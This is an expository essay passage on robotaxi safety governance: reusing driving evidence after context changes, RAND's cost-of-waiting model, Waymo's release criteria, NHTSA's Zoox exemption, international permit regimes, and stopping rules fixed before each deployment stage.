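After a change, operators often either treat old miles as fully relevant or discard them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a method that falls between these two approaches. Its example is a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer with the same software. The assessor states how confident they are that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with this belief and the driving record.

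In an invented example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the failure rate meets the target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount, or one for every eight winter scenarios.

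That exchange rate depends on the example's numbers, so a real operator can't use it. But two lessons seem general. Adding more old evidence helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the new conditions are worse. The method also depends on the direction of the change. An operator going from summer to winter, or from city streets to freeways, would have no reason to be 90% confident that the new conditions were no worse.

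| Change | What may carry over | What the author must argue afresh |
|---|---|---|
| New city | Reliability of the sensors and brakes, and behaviour in situations common to both cities | Local road layouts, laws and weather, maps, roadside support and the human benchmark |
| Freeways | Reliability of the hardware at speeds already tested | Detection at longer range, merging, where a car can safely stop, crash severity and the human benchmark |
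| New software | Knowledge of the streets and their hazards, and the scenarios used to test earlier releases | Everything the changed code can affect, and whether the update has brought back old faults |

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Bishop and colleagues point out that if an update certainly does not reduce safety, using the old version's record is merely pessimistic. That certainty is hard to establish, because an update that fixes one fault may introduce another.

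### The cost of waiting

Caution also leads to deaths if human drivers cover the miles that safer robotaxis could have driven. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND made the best-known version of this argument, modelling American road deaths in 500 possible futures. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of those futures.

| | Early release | Late release |
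|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer than the average human driver | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them. One reason is that the cars start replacing human drivers sooner. Another is that Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster when they drive more. They also accept that a major backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than waiting. Kalra thinks the right point for release probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran the robotics company Nuro at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.)

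The cars' safety is an input to the model. RAND says the model works out the consequences of the user's own assumptions and does not predict how fast safety will improve. A real board does not know whether its cars are 10% safer than human drivers, and Kalra herself calls this the remaining question. The cars also may not get safer as they drive more. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system might only make its failure rate go up and down, with no clear improvement.

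Suppose the example fleet's 200 million miles would replace the same number of human-driven miles, on which 2.4 people would die. Wider deployment would save about 1.7 lives if the fleet's true rate is 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles, but cause 7.6 additional deaths if the rate is 5. It would therefore save lives on average only if the chance of the higher rate is below about 18%.

With a first stage of 40 million miles, the choice becomes whether to postpone the other 160 million. Postponing them would lead to about 1.3 more deaths if the fleet is good and prevent about 6 if it is bad. If the fleet is bad, there is also an 86% chance that the board will have seen at least one death in the first stage, which would serve as a warning. Kalra and Groves give a strong reason not to wait for perfection, but their argument supports starting early more clearly than expanding quickly.

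Looking only at total deaths also hides who bears the risk. A fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians, who get no benefit from the ride, or do most of its early driving in neighbourhoods whose residents had no say in the decision. The estimated total may also be wrong if it assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces one driven by a person, because some replace train journeys or are driven empty. The safety case should give deaths and injuries separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, so that a board can see whether deployment makes one group safer while putting another at greater risk.

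### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about this decision than most operators. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company applies to each new release.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | System safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance, collision rates, blocking traffic, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and scenarios likely to cause severe injury |
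| Problems already found | Severity of software bugs, management of unresolved risks, and monitoring of cars in service |

Several criteria deal directly with uncertainty. The one on collision rates covers both how large the difference from human drivers is and how confident Waymo is in it. The one on severe injuries includes how often new kinds of dangerous scenario are still turning up.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that the company repeats its analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicle platforms. Specialists report on each criterion and suggest targets, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. If uncertainty remains, the board can delay a release or approve it with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually across the fleet, cap total mileage,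 or allow fewer miles in cities where the uncertainty is greater.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. For example, they write one criterion's cut-off as "X%". Waymo sets or confirms its targets before each evaluation, as it should, but failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, and the board uses its judgement to combine all twelve. This has some merit, since the weights in a fixed formula would also reflect judgements, which would be harder to see. But outsiders can't tell whether Waymo has approved a release that missed a target.

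After release, Waymo can suspend all or part of the service through its field safety programme. Single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past, though the paper does not say which. The people it describes as approving releases or checking the process all work for Waymo, so a regulator would need its own grounds and power to intervene.

### The Zoox exemption

Amazon-owned Zoox makes a robotaxi that has no steering wheel or pedals and cannot meet some American vehicle standards. Under an earlier demonstration permit from NHTSA, Zoox could operate only approved vehicles and could not charge fares. In July 2026 the agency exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards so that it could run a commercial service. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026) and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

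The notice describes "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main conditions. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the cars may not drive in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases and file monthly reports of events such as lane departures. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk.

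This is staged deployment in law, but the exemption did not depend on the safety of the driving software. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the ruling's statement that no performance requirements exist for software that replaces a human driver, and that NHTSA cannot demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption. The agency could assess whether the car stops as well as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software will detect a child in the road.

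NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, made the same distinction in a Reuters interview carried by Aletihad (2026). He said the vehicle's systems clearly exceeded the equivalent requirements, but NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". Zoox had recently recalled its software over driving in heavy smoke (Transport Topics, *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*). Doubt about the software therefore did not determine whether Zoox got the exemption, but it does affect what Zoox may do under it.

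Whether these conditions apply also depends on the car's design. They bind neither Waymo, whose current fleet needs no such exemption, nor Tesla, which has not applied for one for its Cybercab. A fleet with steering wheels can face less federal scrutiny before launch than a fleet without them, even if its record is thin and the other fleet's is long.

This could change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to help create the first performance standards for automated vehicles. A House committee's draft bill from May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, showing that each is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven one. However, Baker Donelson describes wider efforts in Congress to update vehicle regulation as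 apparently stalled.

### Permits in California, Britain and Europe

Even with the federal exemption, Zoox still needs state authorisations, and California requires several, according to the law firm Hunton. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. The DMV can suspend its permits, as it did with Cruise's. A draft of the state's 2026 rules, published in April 2025, would also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions. These narrower powers matter because a regulator that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate to act on a moderate doubt.

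Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. Ministers authorise a vehicle to drive itself in specified places and circumstances, so they can narrow the permission if there is doubt about rain or motorways. They can also vary, suspend or withdraw it later. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the main scheme needs further regulations, and the government has planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

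The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must show an approval authority how they manage safety in a defined operating domain, so a gap in the evidence can narrow the approval. National authorities can restrict or withdraw vehicles that pose a serious risk. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers only automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads with a driver ready to take over, so it would not help to approve a robotaxi.

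### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Permission to expand should come with rules, written before the stage begins, for pausing or shrinking the fleet. Each rule needs a numerical threshold, a response, and a named person who can order that response without asking whoever is responsible for growth. The table gives three possible rules for the example fleet's 40-million-mile stage, with the chance that each would be triggered during the stage.

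| Event | Response | If injuries and deaths match the fleet's estimates | If they match the human benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 injury crashes in any of the four blocks of 10 million miles | Stop adding cars and review every crash | 3.5% | Over 99.9% |
| One death | Withdraw the cars from the conditions of the crash until investigators find the cause | 13% | 38% |
| Two deaths | Return to the previous fleet size | 1% | 8% |

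The first rule works well: at the human rate, the fleet would have a 96% chance of reaching 13 injury crashes in the first block alone. The two rules on deaths are much weaker, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would probably trigger neither. They are meant to catch a much higher death rate. At 5 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have a 59% chance of at least two deaths in the stage.

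Some rules for stopping expansion should be based on missing knowledge instead of harm. The board could stop expansion if more than five crash records have lacked an injury status for a month, or if new software changes how the cars detect objects. It should also pause expansion if staff find that the operator left an important fact out of a report, since a regulator may pause it for the same reason.

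A threshold set after the results are known is easy to adjust to fit them. Suppose the first block ends with 14 injury crashes and there is no written rule. A manager could exclude two that other drivers caused and argue that 12 is not so many, although the human benchmark includes such crashes. Another might suggest acting only at 16, to allow for bad luck. That would lower the chance of detecting, within one block, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers from 96% to 84%, and the threshold could be raised again to 18 next time.

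Rules made after the event can also be too harsh. Even if the fleet's death rate is 0.36 per 100 million miles, there is about a 56% chance of at least one death over the three stages. If nobody has said so beforehand, the first death will look like proof that the safety case was wrong, and officials may close a service that is safer than the drivers who would replace it. The operator should publish the 56% figure with its plan, along with what it will do if someone dies.

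The board may have a good reason to change a rule, for example if a new reporting law doubles the number of minor injuries it hears about. It should then record who asked for the change and why, keep the old rule for the current stage, and apply the new one from the next stage.
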